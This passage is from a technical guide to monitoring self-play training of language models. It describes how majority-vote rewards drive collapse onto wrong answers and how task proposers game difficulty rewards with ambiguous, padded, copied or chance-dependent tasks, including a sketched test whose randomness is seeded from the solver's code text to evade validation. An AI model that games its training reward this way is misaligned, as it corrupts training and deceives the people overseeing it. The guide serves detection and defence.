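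With other verifiers, errors in opposite directions can cancel. If a judge model wrongly accepts 10% of all attempts and wrongly rejects another 10%, the gap is zero. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) also tracks reward accuracy, the share of attempts whose training reward matches the reward they would have received if scored against the true answer. In the judge example, reward accuracy is 80%, so the errors show up even though the gap is zero.

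### Logging the gap during training

1. At each solver step, pick about 5% of the tasks in the batch at random.
2. Save every attempt at those tasks with its reward, leaving out any bonus for format or penalty for length.
3. Score the attempts with an independent check, such as a reference judge's answer for mathematics or a larger set of tests for code.
4. Record the mean reward, the grounded accuracy and the gap over the last 200 tasks.

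Checking eight of the 128 questions in each step gives 200 checked questions every 25 steps. The standard error depends more on the number of questions than on the number of attempts, because all attempts at a question share one label. In the example above, 200 questions give a standard error of about 0.016 when the gap is 0.15 and 0.032 when it is 0.30, so the rise in the gap is about four times its standard error.

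The check is reliable only if its result never influences the reward or the choice of training tasks. If the training software discards tasks that fail the check, the proposer and solver start adapting to the check, and a small gap no longer shows that the reward is sound.

Even a healthy run can have a gap between reward and accuracy. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with rewards for correct answers. They calculated the difference between the majority-vote reward and accuracy in both runs. It grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the majority-vote run and stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 in the other. A monitor should therefore flag a rise above the run's early level.

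The normal gap between mean reward and accuracy also depends on the reward formula. Some runs reward each attempt with the share of the group that gave the same answer. If ten of 16 attempts are right and the other six give six different wrong answers, the mean reward is 0.41 and the accuracy is 0.63, so the gap is −0.21. Gaps from runs with different reward formulas are not comparable.

### How rewarding agreement produces a single answer

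Under a majority-vote reward, GRPO makes the attempts that gave the most frequent answer more likely and all the others less likely, including any that were right. The frequent answer is then even more likely to win the next vote. Once every attempt gives that answer, the reward no longer changes the solver.

In He and colleagues' formula for the speed of this process, each update would multiply the odds of the most frequent answer by e^(1/β) if it fully optimised the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the current policy. With β = 1, an answer with a 40% share would go to 64%, 83% and 93% in three updates. Real updates move only part of the way to that optimum, but He and colleagues prove that the share still converges to 1 if the most frequent answer stays the same and each update makes some progress. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

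To test this, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 attempts per step. The answer that was most frequent at the start rose from 7% to 15% of attempts, depending on the problem, to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. An answer can therefore come to dominate even if it starts far from a majority.

The table shows how the measurements change for one question with 16 attempts. When the most frequent answer is wrong, four attempts are right in the first row, two in the second and none in the third.

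| Attempts giving the most frequent answer | Different answers | Agreement rate | Reward variance | Gap if that answer is right | Gap if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

As the solver converges on an answer, agreement rises, the number of different answers falls, and reward variance barely changes before dropping to zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Rising agreement is also normal in healthy training. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the majority-vote reward rose almost as fast in the run that rewarded correct answers.

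A solver that converges separately on the first majority answer to each question usually ends up more accurate than a single attempt was before training. If the first vote is right on 60% of questions, for example, accuracy ends at 60%. Accuracy can fall towards zero only if the majority answers change, and the proof by He and colleagues assumes they don't.

When the reward comes from a majority vote, a solver can earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, without using the question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that after 1,200 steps of majority-vote training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered every problem with "1", surrounded by unrelated words. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that correctly worked out a mass of 68.4 grams and then gave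 0 as its final answer. Every attempt ended with 0, so each earned a reward of 1.

This kind of collapse is detectable without any labels. A monitor can take one final answer from each of 200 different questions and calculate how often two questions have the same answer:

Σ q²

where q is the share of questions with a given answer and the sum runs over all answers. If "1" is the answer to a fifth of the questions and the rest all differ, the result is about 0.04. If every answer is "1", it is 1. Small whole numbers are common in mathematics, so the baseline should come from the first round. The measure misses wrong answers that are specific to each question, which only the gap reveals.

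Policy entropy is a poor substitute for counting final answers because it can either fall or rise during majority-vote training. In experiments by He and colleagues, it fell faster with majority voting than with correct rewards. But Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote almost random text before its fixed answer, which raises entropy, and Wilson and colleagues saw entropy rise sharply after step 15 of their majority-vote run.

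### Seven combinations of reward and gate

Pu and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of the gap between reward and correctness in a self-generated curriculum. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output. Each run lasted up to 700 steps, with eight solver tasks per step and 16 attempts at each task.

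They varied three parts of the loop:

- The solver earns either 1 for matching the executor's output or the share of the 16 attempts that agree with its answer.
- The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight separate attempts. Success means matching either the executor's output or the output that the proposer claimed when it wrote the task.
- With the gate on, a program must run and give the same output twice to enter the pool. With the gate off, any response in a readable format enters.

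They repeated the experiment in an artificial language with 15 operators and two integer variables. Every valid expression has exactly one integer result, and the model could not have learned the language before training. The table gives final accuracy on test tasks of the same kind.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
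| True outputs | True outputs | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True outputs | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed outputs | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The outcome of every Python run depended on the gate. One gated run learned even though neither of its rewards used true outputs. The ungated runs also fell to near zero on two other kinds of coding task. In the two ungated Python runs that rewarded agreement, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, when the solver's attempts almost always agreed and were almost always wrong.

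The results for the artificial language are less clear. The test has 150 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. Pu and colleagues describe the run that scored 0.58 as staying at the baseline and the run that scored 0.60 as learning, but this difference is well within the error. The fall to 0.18 is far outside it, and shows that rewarding agreement can cause collapse even when no task has an ambiguous output.

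### Ambiguous programs and proposers that know the answers

The ungated Python runs that rewarded true outputs collapsed for a different reason. Their pools filled with the ambiguous programs described earlier, which have several possible outputs when the executor records only one. The solver could therefore predict a valid output and still get no reward. Neither of the equivalent runs in the artificial language collapsed, which supports this explanation.

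Ambiguity may not be the whole cause, because a noisy reward would not obviously lower accuracy from 14% to below 1%. With the gate off, programs that fail to run also enter the pool, and training on them may have taught the solver more systematic errors.

The gap between training reward and grounded accuracy can fail to reveal this problem. If the executor supplies both values, they are equal by definition and the gap is zero, however bad the tasks are. An independent check has to run each sampled program several more times, in separate processes with different hash seeds, and count the programs whose output changes.

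Pu and colleagues also report that when the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, the run collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used true outputs. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that such a proposer writes cleaner and more precise programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to agree, so the solver reaches a shared wrong answer sooner.

Another possible explanation is that this proposer's reward is highest when the solver is wrong. That may favor tasks on which the solver's shared answer is false, and the agreement reward then reinforces that answer. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, and the comparison rests on one pair of Python runs. In the artificial language, the run whose proposer used true outputs ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The safest conclusion is that using true answers only in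 the proposer's reward does not protect a run.

### How much contamination opens the gap

Pu and colleagues also trained seven runs in which the gate let through a fixed share of invalid programs, ranging from 0 to 100% across runs. In every run, the solver's reward was agreement and the proposer's reward used claimed outputs. They averaged the measurements from late in training.

With a 5% leak, the gap was 0.44, compared with 0.16 under a strict gate, but accuracy on output prediction was almost the same (0.668 and 0.674). Accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but only 0.004 with a 40% leak. At 40%, a broader average that included other coding tasks was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. This average fell below its starting value only at 70% (0.305 against 0.316).

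The gap therefore responded to contamination too light to lower test accuracy. But each leak rate was tested in a separate run, so the experiment does not establish that the gap rises before accuracy falls within a single run, or how many steps of warning it gives.

With a 40% leak, the broader average looked healthy only in comparison with the untrained model. The average reached 0.619 under a strict gate, so the run with the leak had lost nearly all of the normal gain. Comparing that run with a known good one would have revealed the problem.

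The closest thing to evidence about timing is a run that began with a strict gate and switched to a 5% leak at step 150. Its accuracy matched that of the strict run until step 400, then fell to 0.420 at step 450, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. At step 500 the two were at 0.481 and 0.686. Damage can therefore appear hundreds of steps after its cause. Pu and colleagues report only this run's accuracy, so we don't know whether the gap rose before the accuracy fell.

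This result is also hard to reconcile with the 0.668 from the run that had a 5% leak from the start, because less contamination should not have done more damage. Results may vary widely between runs, in which case the thresholds of 5%, 40% and 70% are only rough.

A leak rate is also different from the share of invalid tasks in the pool. A 40% leak makes 29% of the admitted tasks invalid if half of all proposals are invalid, and 78% if 90% of proposals are. A monitor should record the share in the pool, because that is what the solver trains on. Pu and colleagues point out that the limits on verifier noise found with fixed tasks would not have predicted a collapse at a 40% leak.

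The run with the strict gate had the best accuracy of the seven, even though fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool late in the run. In another gated run, accuracy rose quickly until step 160 while new tasks were arriving, then more slowly until step 440 as the solver reused old ones, and then stopped improving. The share of proposals admitted rose only in runs that had already collapsed. A low share with a small gap therefore suggests that a run has exhausted its tasks, while a rising share with a large gap is a reason for concern. Pu and colleagues attribute the low share to a limit on difficulty, although the gate they define tests only validity.

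### Self-rewarded training on fixed tasks

In experiments, majority-vote training can collapse even on fixed sets of human-written problems, which are mostly well posed. This casts doubt on Pu and colleagues' conclusion that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable, whatever the reward.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, with 16 problems per step and 32 attempts at each. Accuracy on three other competition sets at first rose about as fast as it did when the model was trained with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy with correct answers kept improving. When the model was trained on MATH, an easier set, accuracy collapsed only if training went beyond two passes through the problems. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also collapsed when it was trained on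 DAPO, but stayed stable when it was trained on MATH.

He et al. found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, then tried to prevent the fall by changing the training settings. More attempts per problem brought it on sooner. Runs with 32 attempts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. More attempts make the vote more reliable, but they also strengthen the push towards the majority answer. A penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

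They conclude that training on rewards a model derives from its own outputs inevitably leads to collapse. Their comparison of models gives a reason for caution about this conclusion, since a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout training.

Pu and colleagues' gated runs may have ended too early to show this kind of collapse. At eight tasks per step, their 700 steps used at most 5,600 solver tasks, while Shafayat and colleagues' model had trained on 6,400 to 9,600 problems by the time its accuracy peaked.

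The number of different problems also affects whether training collapses. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO, and training consistently collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. With 32 problems the solver moved much less from its starting point, probably because it could learn an answer for each problem without changing its general behaviour. A self-generated curriculum that keeps supplying new tasks is more like the larger subsets.

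R-Zero has two features that make collapse onto one answer less likely. First, its pseudo-labels stay fixed while the solver trains in each round, so the solver cannot change them by converging on one answer. Shafayat and colleagues found that training was more stable with fixed labels, which they took from the untrained model. Second, R-Zero's difficulty filter would reject almost every question if the solver began to answer "1" to everything, and the admission share would fall towards zero.

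### Which signals change before accuracy falls?

In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, the agreement reward and the trained model's distance from the original model (measured as KL divergence) both jumped at about the same time as test accuracy fell. These jumps confirm that the reward no longer tracks correctness, but they gave little or no advance warning.

High agreement alone can also cause false alarms. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, the agreement reward quickly approached 1 and settled at about 0.9, yet test accuracy did not fall over three passes through the data. They suggest the solver had little left to gain from more agreement. Selecting the easy problems by the untrained model's agreement rate worked as well as selecting them with correct answers.

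The best early indicator in their experiments was accuracy on a small labelled set. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and stopped where accuracy on those problems peaked. Performance on the other test sets was close to its best at the same step. This method identifies a good checkpoint with very few labels, but it does not predict the decline.

The accuracy of the majority answer is another possible warning signal. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that this accuracy fell sharply during ordinary majority-vote training of three Qwen models, but stayed stable with a method that also uses rephrased versions of each question.

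He et al. propose comparing base models before a full training run by their Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from later training with correct answers. The test used less than a fifth of the tokens full training runs would have needed.

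A threshold of 1% is far too late for monitoring, because almost every reward is wrong by then. A monitor would have to act on a much earlier fall in reward accuracy. He et al. also say the indicator needs no correct answers, but their formula for reward accuracy compares every reward with the correct one.

A solver can improve elsewhere even when the gap is large on a few tasks. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers were right and agreement was still rising, so the gap on those problems must have been large. Yet accuracy improved on two other competition sets.

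Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that each update combines the effects of many questions. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels therefore largely cancel out if they push in unrelated directions, but add up if they push in the same direction.

In one experiment, researchers gave wrong rewards to a fifth of a 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses and compared the resulting update with the update from correct rewards. When they chose the responses at random, the estimated cosine between the two updates was 1 within sampling error. When they chose the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, it was 0.29. When they used the same rule to make 31% of the rewards wrong, it fell to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. Errors from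 majority voting had a similar effect to random errors.

Despite the cancellation, majority-vote rewards improved accuracy less than rewards based on correct answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-attempt majority vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with the former and to 84.5% with the latter. These runs were short and used human-written problems. In a self-generated curriculum, the errors may have more in common, especially if the proposer keeps returning to one type of problem, as R-Zero's did. When the gap rises, someone should therefore read a sample of the wrongly rewarded attempts and check whether they share a length, a format, a type of problem or a final answer.

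## Detecting task generators that game their reward

A proposer can earn more reward while its tasks get worse. Most proposers earn reward for tasks that the solver solves only some of the time. An intermediate pass rate may mean the solver is partway through learning a skill, but a task decided by a coin toss can have the same pass rate and so earn the same reward.

Absolute Zero's proposer, for example, earns 1 − s unless all attempts or none succeed. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the average reward is

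1 − p − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts per task, the proposer's expected reward is highest, at 0.65, when the solver's probability of success on each attempt, p, is about 0.26. A proposer that could set p directly would get this maximum expected reward in every round, regardless of what the solver learned.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses this problem for agents that repair software. The proposer inserts a bug into a working program and also supplies the tests, so the simplest exploit is a test that passes at random with the probability that maximizes the proposer's reward. If a validation check requires the same result on every run, the test can derive its random number from the text of the solver's code, so that repeated runs of the same code agree while each new attempt still passes or fails at random. This argument is theoretical,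 and the paper suggests that a model without information about its training setup may never find the exploit.

A proposer can get a similar result less deliberately by adjusting one kind of difficulty. The paper's examples are multiplying longer and longer numbers and chaining problems together. A solver that gets each of three unrelated questions right 80% of the time gets all three right 51% of the time.

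| How the task reaches its pass rate | Example | Trace in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | "In how many ways can four people sit at a table?" (24 in a row, 6 in a circle) | A stronger solver splits between the same answers; the gate or reference judge rejects more tasks |
| Long arithmetic | The product of two 12-digit numbers | Numbers get longer each round; a solver with a calculator is always right |
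| Several problems joined | Three unrelated questions whose answers the solver must add up | Statements get longer; the pass rate is close to the product of the parts' pass rates |
| Needless conditions | A question about an even number n adds that n² is not negative | Statements get longer; deleting a condition leaves the answer unchanged |
| Outcome that depends on chance | A test that passes in one run out of four | Reruns disagree; a stronger solver does no better |
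| Copy of an example in the prompt | A known theorem with its variables renamed | High similarity to the prompt once the names match |

Longer statements and more rejections are weak evidence of gaming on their own, because real increases in difficulty can cause both. Reruns and a stronger solver provide clearer evidence.

A test that passes in a quarter of its runs will give the same result five times in a row 24% of the time and ten times in a row 6% of the time, so ten runs are a better check. Adding a harmless comment to the code before each run also exposes tests that depend on the code's text.

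For the other check, a stronger solver can attempt each sampled task eight times, and a person can read every task it solves six times or fewer. This flags 96% of tasks whose outcome is a coin toss, but only 6% of tasks the stronger solver gets right 95% of the time. Some flagged tasks will simply be hard for both models.

### How a theorem proposer degenerated

The best-documented case is the Lean experiment mentioned earlier, in which Bailey and colleagues had 3,323 target theorems. They used three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs, as the solver, the proposer and a third role called the Guide. Each round has four steps:

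1. For each target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes one simpler, related theorem.
2. The solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times, and the Lean compiler checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proved in more than half of its attempts.
4. The proposer earns 1 − s, or nothing if every attempt failed or if s was in the top 30% of the batch. The full method multiplies this reward by the Guide's score.

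The Guide stays fixed during training. It rates each new theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and its premises as 1 if any are redundant and 0 otherwise. The score is

max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. This covers conclusions that join several unrelated alternatives with "or".

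Without the Guide, the share of theorems with "or" in their conclusions rose to more than 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets. The average conclusion grew nearly ten times as long as a target's. A likely reason is that "A or B or C" is provable if any part is, so adding alternatives can make a statement provable while hiding which part to prove.

The collapse appeared at about 4 million proof attempts, after the hundredth round. The number of theorems suitable for training the solver rose substantially at about the same time, so a monitor that counted usable tasks would have shown an improvement. Bailey and colleagues say they saw the problem only because they trained for longer than earlier studies did.

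During a long test run, the researchers repeatedly read through the generated theorems, identified their flaws, and changed the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. The full method's theorems then stayed close to the targets in length and in their use of "or". Because the Guide penalises complex conclusions, this mainly shows that the proposer learned to satisfy the Guide. The share of targets proved is a more independent test.

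| Version | Generated theorems | Targets proved |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Stayed similar to the targets in form | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Became long, with many alternatives | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer, no Guide | Soon became too easy | Fewer than without the Guide, more than with no proposer |
| No Guide and no target in the prompt | Often hard for the solver | No more than with no proposer |

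The ceilings are estimates of where each curve would level off. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main curve to random halves of its data, the estimated ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If both ceilings are that uncertain, the 1.6-point gap between them is only about one standard error. The full method was ahead throughout training, which strengthens the case for it, but the comparison appears to rest on one run of each version.

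The version without the Guide also kept most of the gain over training with no proposer. The results are therefore strong evidence that the theorems degenerated, but they only weakly indicate how much this reduced the solver's performance. Showing the proposer an unsolved target made a larger difference than using the Guide.

The solver can also cause the proposer's reward to fall. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm related to GRPO, the solver's outputs became almost deterministic. Most theorems then had a pass rate of zero or one, so the proposer had almost no reward to learn from. They released scripts for removing the Guide, freezing the proposer and hiding the targets, so others can repeat these comparisons.

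### Comparing the proposer's reward with outside benefit

A monitor should mainly compare the proposer's reward with the solver's score on held-out tasks, counting only the part of the reward based on pass rates, without bonuses or penalties. If this part rises for several rounds while the held-out score stays flat or falls, the proposer is probably getting better at hitting the target pass rate without writing more useful tasks.

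A rising reward alone does not show that a generator is gaming it. In Bailey and colleagues' full method, the part of the reward based on pass rates rose while the solver kept proving new targets. Comparing the reward with the solver's progress also requires a window of several rounds, to distinguish real gains from evaluation noise.

A control run in which the proposer receives no reward shows what effect the reward has. *CompassPlay* includes such a control for Absolute Zero with a 7-billion-parameter coding model.

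| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver's reward only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Solver's reward and difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |

The difficulty reward added about two points on coding, which resembles the generated tasks, but did not improve mathematics scores. The control is a single run, and the last row averages three runs with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.1 points, so the small difference in mathematics is not evidence of harm.

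The software-repair study found even less benefit from a difficulty reward with a 32-billion-parameter model. Rewarding the proposer for every bug that passed the validity checks worked almost as well as a reward that also depended on the solver's pass rate. The paper suggests that a pass rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the proposer to learn from. However, R-Zero's solvers improved more with a trained proposer, so these results do not justify removing the difficulty reward everywhere.

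Changing the shape of the difficulty reward may help, but the evidence conflicts. *SPICE* (2025), whose proposer writes questions from documents, reports an overall score of 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's, and 44.9 with a reward based on the variance of the solver's results. However, Chae and colleagues found that a reward like R-Zero's lowered accuracy in Absolute Zero.

A reward based on something other than difficulty can lead to a different exploit. In a second experiment on Bailey and colleagues' targets, *CompassPlay* showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved. The cosine reward described earlier used that proof as its reference. The proposer could easily earn this reward by copying the theorem, and by round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by the share of words that differed from the original theorem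 kept near-copies below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150.

However, the copying did not obviously hurt the solver. Over rounds 15 to 115, the run with copying had proved an average of 3.1 more targets than a run with the difficulty reward. A run with a reward for novelty alone produced no copies at round 115 but averaged 7.9 fewer targets, and a run combining the two rewards averaged 13.6 more. These differences are small relative to the 3,323 targets, and each method was run only once. Signs of gaming are therefore a reason to check the held-out score, but they do not prove that training has stopped helping.

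### Two small collapses in student projects

Two student projects from Stanford's CS224R course document failures on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Both projects used solvers with 0.5 billion parameters and tested them on 50 puzzles.

In one project, the proposer was a tiny network that chose difficulty settings, and a program generated puzzles to match. The proposer's reward was p(1 − p), where p is the solver's pass rate, so it was highest when the solver passed half the time. The solver's average accuracy fell from 48.9% at step 25 to 47.6% at step 44 and 40.5% after about 100 steps. By comparison, accuracy was 59.0% after training on a fixed dataset and 49.4% with randomly chosen settings.

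Much like the proposer that only lengthens multiplications, this proposer settled on a single hard setting, and its entropy dropped to zero. A stronger bonus for varied settings raised accuracy to about 51%, and filling half of each batch from the fixed dataset raised it to about 58%. Recording how often the proposer chooses each setting would reveal this collapse without needing any test puzzles.

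In *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, Allen and Stäblein trained a language model to write puzzles for a solver. With a high learning rate and a weak penalty for moving away from its starting point, the proposer drifted towards easy puzzles. The solver's pass rate approached one and the proposer's reward fell to zero. This was unstable training rather than gaming, because the proposer lost reward. On the test set, the solver failed all 16 attempts at 19 puzzles and solved another 19 in at least 12 of 16 attempts.

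A more cautious version had the opposite problem and produced puzzles that were too hard. A batching error made this worse by discarding all the solvable puzzles whenever there were fewer than eight, so the proposer received no reward on 71% of steps. The software should have recorded the pass rate on those steps as missing, but it recorded zero, which lowered the reported average from 0.17 to 0.05.

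The run with the error fixed was the clearest example of reward rising without outside benefit. Pass rates moved into the target range, and the solver's training reward was the highest of any run with a proposer. But its accuracy on the test puzzles at step 40 was 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary training on existing puzzles. Training reward later collapsed and recovered, while test accuracy had fallen to 36.2% by about step 99. With one run per version and 50 puzzles, differences of less than about ten points are inconclusive, but the final gap was 18 points.

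### Shallow questions for search agents

A search agent answers questions by looking up documents, so a useful question often requires it to combine facts from several of them. Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, found that proposers trained with earlier methods tended to write simple questions needing only one fact. Their own proposer earns the most when exactly one of the solver's five attempts is right:

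reward = (5 − k)/4 for k correct answers, or 0 if k is 0 or 5

This leaves the proposer an incentive to write ambiguous questions. Suppose a question has five equally defensible answers, one of which is the reference, and the solver picks among them at random. The proposer's average reward is then 0.59, close to the 0.67 it could earn by setting the pass rate exactly. Yue and colleagues require documents to support each step and the final answer, but acknowledge that this does not remove all wrong or ambiguous answers.

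*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes questions that only appear to need several documents. For example, a proposer might read one page about a composer and another about the composer's birthplace, then ask which river runs through that town. If the composer's page also names the river, the solver needs only that page. The solver may still fail half the time, so the pass rate does not reveal the shortcut.

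They therefore reward the proposer according to h, the smallest number of different searches in any successful attempt:

reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × min(h/10, 1)

If three successful attempts used two, seven and nine searches, h is the minimum, 2, and the reward is 0.36. Using the average, six, would raise the reward to 0.68 even though one attempt found a shortcut that took only two searches. Before the solver sees a question, a frozen copy of the starting model also checks that the question is valid and discards it if the copy can answer it without searching.

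The full method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average on six search benchmarks from 38.2% to 51.5%, though other changes, such as a penalty for opening too many documents per search, contributed to that gain. The smallest number of searches is worth measuring even in a run that does not reward it. If the reward includes it, though, a proposer could raise the number with obscure wording that makes the right page hard to find.

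Other systems need checks against badly formed tasks. *Search Self-play* (2025) rewards the proposer with 1 minus the pass rate even when every attempt fails, so an unanswerable question would receive the highest reward. It screens questions with fixed rules and checks that a model can answer them from the proposer's own search results. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about video, uses a program to filter questions because free-form wording can be ambiguous or give away the answer. *G-Zero* (Huang et al.) penalises hints over a set length because a proposer could otherwise gain reward by padding them.

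### Reading about 50 tasks each round

Automatic traces cover only exploits that someone has anticipated. Reading a sample of tasks can reveal others, and at two minutes per task, a sample of fewer than 60 takes less than two hours.

1. Before training, write down fixed categories: sound; ambiguous or unanswerable; routine calculation; several problems joined; needless conditions; dependent on chance; copied; and other faults.
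2. Each round, draw 50 tasks at random from those the gate admitted.
3. Mix in ten tasks from the first round and hide which round each task came from, so that readers do not become stricter or more lenient without anyone noticing.
4. Solve or run each task before choosing a category. Give it one main category and note any other faults.
5. Have a second person classify 20 of the tasks, and settle differences by improving the written definitions.
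6. Keep the categories fixed. If a new fault appears often under "other", add a category and reclassify the earlier samples.
7. Separately, read the ten tasks that earned the proposer the most reward and the ten longest. These are good places to find exploits, but leave them out of the percentages because they are not a random sample.

If a fault affects a share q of admitted tasks, a random sample of 50 contains no affected tasks with probability (1 − q)^50, which is 36% when q is 2%, 8% when q is 5% and 0.5% when q is 10%. Finding none therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the fault affects at most about 6% of admitted tasks. It does not rule out a rarer fault or one the readers cannot recognise, such as a random test hidden in complicated code.

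The sample can detect a major change, but not a gradual one. A rise from 2 faulty tasks to 10 is about 2.5 times its standard error, while a rise from 5 to 10 is only 1.4 times. Combining three rounds gives 150 tasks, and if none are faulty, the upper limit on the average fault rate over those rounds falls to about 2%. A change as large as that in Bailey and colleagues' run without the Guide would be obvious from a single sample.

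## Combining the measurements into alarms and decisions

A monitoring schedule should take the measurements that need little time or computing at every step, and the more demanding ones once per round or less often. Counting unanimous groups takes almost no computing time, while reading 50 tasks takes a person almost two hours. The table gives rough estimates of what each measurement requires in a run like R-Zero. With 128 questions per batch, the solver in such a run writes about 96,000 answers per round, most of them to label the 8,000 proposed questions.

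| When | What to measure | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every solver step | Mean reward; unanimous successes and failures; repeated final answers; response length; policy entropy on 50 fixed prompts | Under 1% more answers, all for the entropy prompts |
| Every solver step, on 5% of tasks | Reward-accuracy gap | Reference answers to about 100 questions per round |
| Every round | Admission share; histograms of pass rates; counts of problem types; learnable information gain | A model sorts 200 questions; the gain takes 0.35 GPU-hours |
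| Every round | Three held-out sets of 500 problems | 1,500 answers, under 2% of the total |
| Every round | Audit of 200 tasks; reading of 50 | 3,200 answers from the reference judge; about five hours of human work |
| Every three rounds | Cross-evaluation table; pass@8 on 500 human-written problems; a second judge on 100 tasks | About 14,000 answers, plus the second judge |

A team short on time should drop the held-out benchmark and the audit last. Most of the other measurements can be made later, as long as the software saves every proposal, attempt and verdict, and a checkpoint of both models each round. A 4-billion-parameter model takes up about 8 gigabytes.

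Measuring at every step matters because a run can fail within a round. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training runs for agents in which the reward collapsed about 15 steps after the number of turns per episode jumped. R-Zero's solver trains for only 15 steps per round, so a check at the end of each round could miss a warning that short.

### The diagnostics in Test-Time Self-Play

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) gives a published example of such logging. It trains Qwen3-8B separately for each of 28 hard programming problems. For each target problem, a proposer writes related problems with reference programs, and an executor runs those programs to get the outputs used to grade the solver. Training lasts 50 steps per target and never uses the target's own tests.

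| Measurement | Result | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected proposals, by type of failure | Fell during training; invalid output was the most common type | A proposer that writes unusable tasks |
| Proposer's mean reward, and the mean of its four best | Mean stayed low; the best four were much higher | No tasks of suitable difficulty |
| Current solver and untrained model on the same new problems | Solver moved ahead, in the one example shown | A solver that is not learning even the generated tasks |
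| Policy entropy | Rose gradually in the proposer; stayed stable in the solver | Collapse onto a few outputs |
| Vendi score of the reference programs, added up over training | Rose | Repetition |
| Similarity of the problem text to the target | Peaked early, then fell | Drift away from the target |

Yoshiyama and colleagues logged these measures only for analysis and did not use them as rewards, as filters or to choose checkpoints. They reported results from converged checkpoints rather than the checkpoint that scored best on the hidden tests. But the first two rows summarise the filter and the reward that shaped training, so only the other four are independent of training.

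The diagnostics describe runs that stayed stable, so they cannot show which measure would have warned of a collapse. Most of the curves are averages over all 28 targets, including nine that the untrained model solved at most 10% of the time and on which training barely helped, so a reader cannot tell whether the unsuccessful runs looked different. A cumulative diversity score rises as long as new batches add anything, so the amount added at each step would be more informative. No diagnostic checks whether a problem's written statement matches its reference program, and an audit would look for such mismatches.

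The comparison with the untrained model is the most useful of the six for other runs, but it requires extra attempts. If the untrained model makes eight attempts at each of the 16 new problems in a step, it adds 128 attempts to the solver's 384, an increase of a third. Running the comparison every fifth step reduces the average increase to about 7%.

### Why a measure loses value once training uses it

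A measure is informative when it usually changes with the property of interest. Training on the measure favours any change that improves the score, including changes that leave the property unchanged or make it worse.

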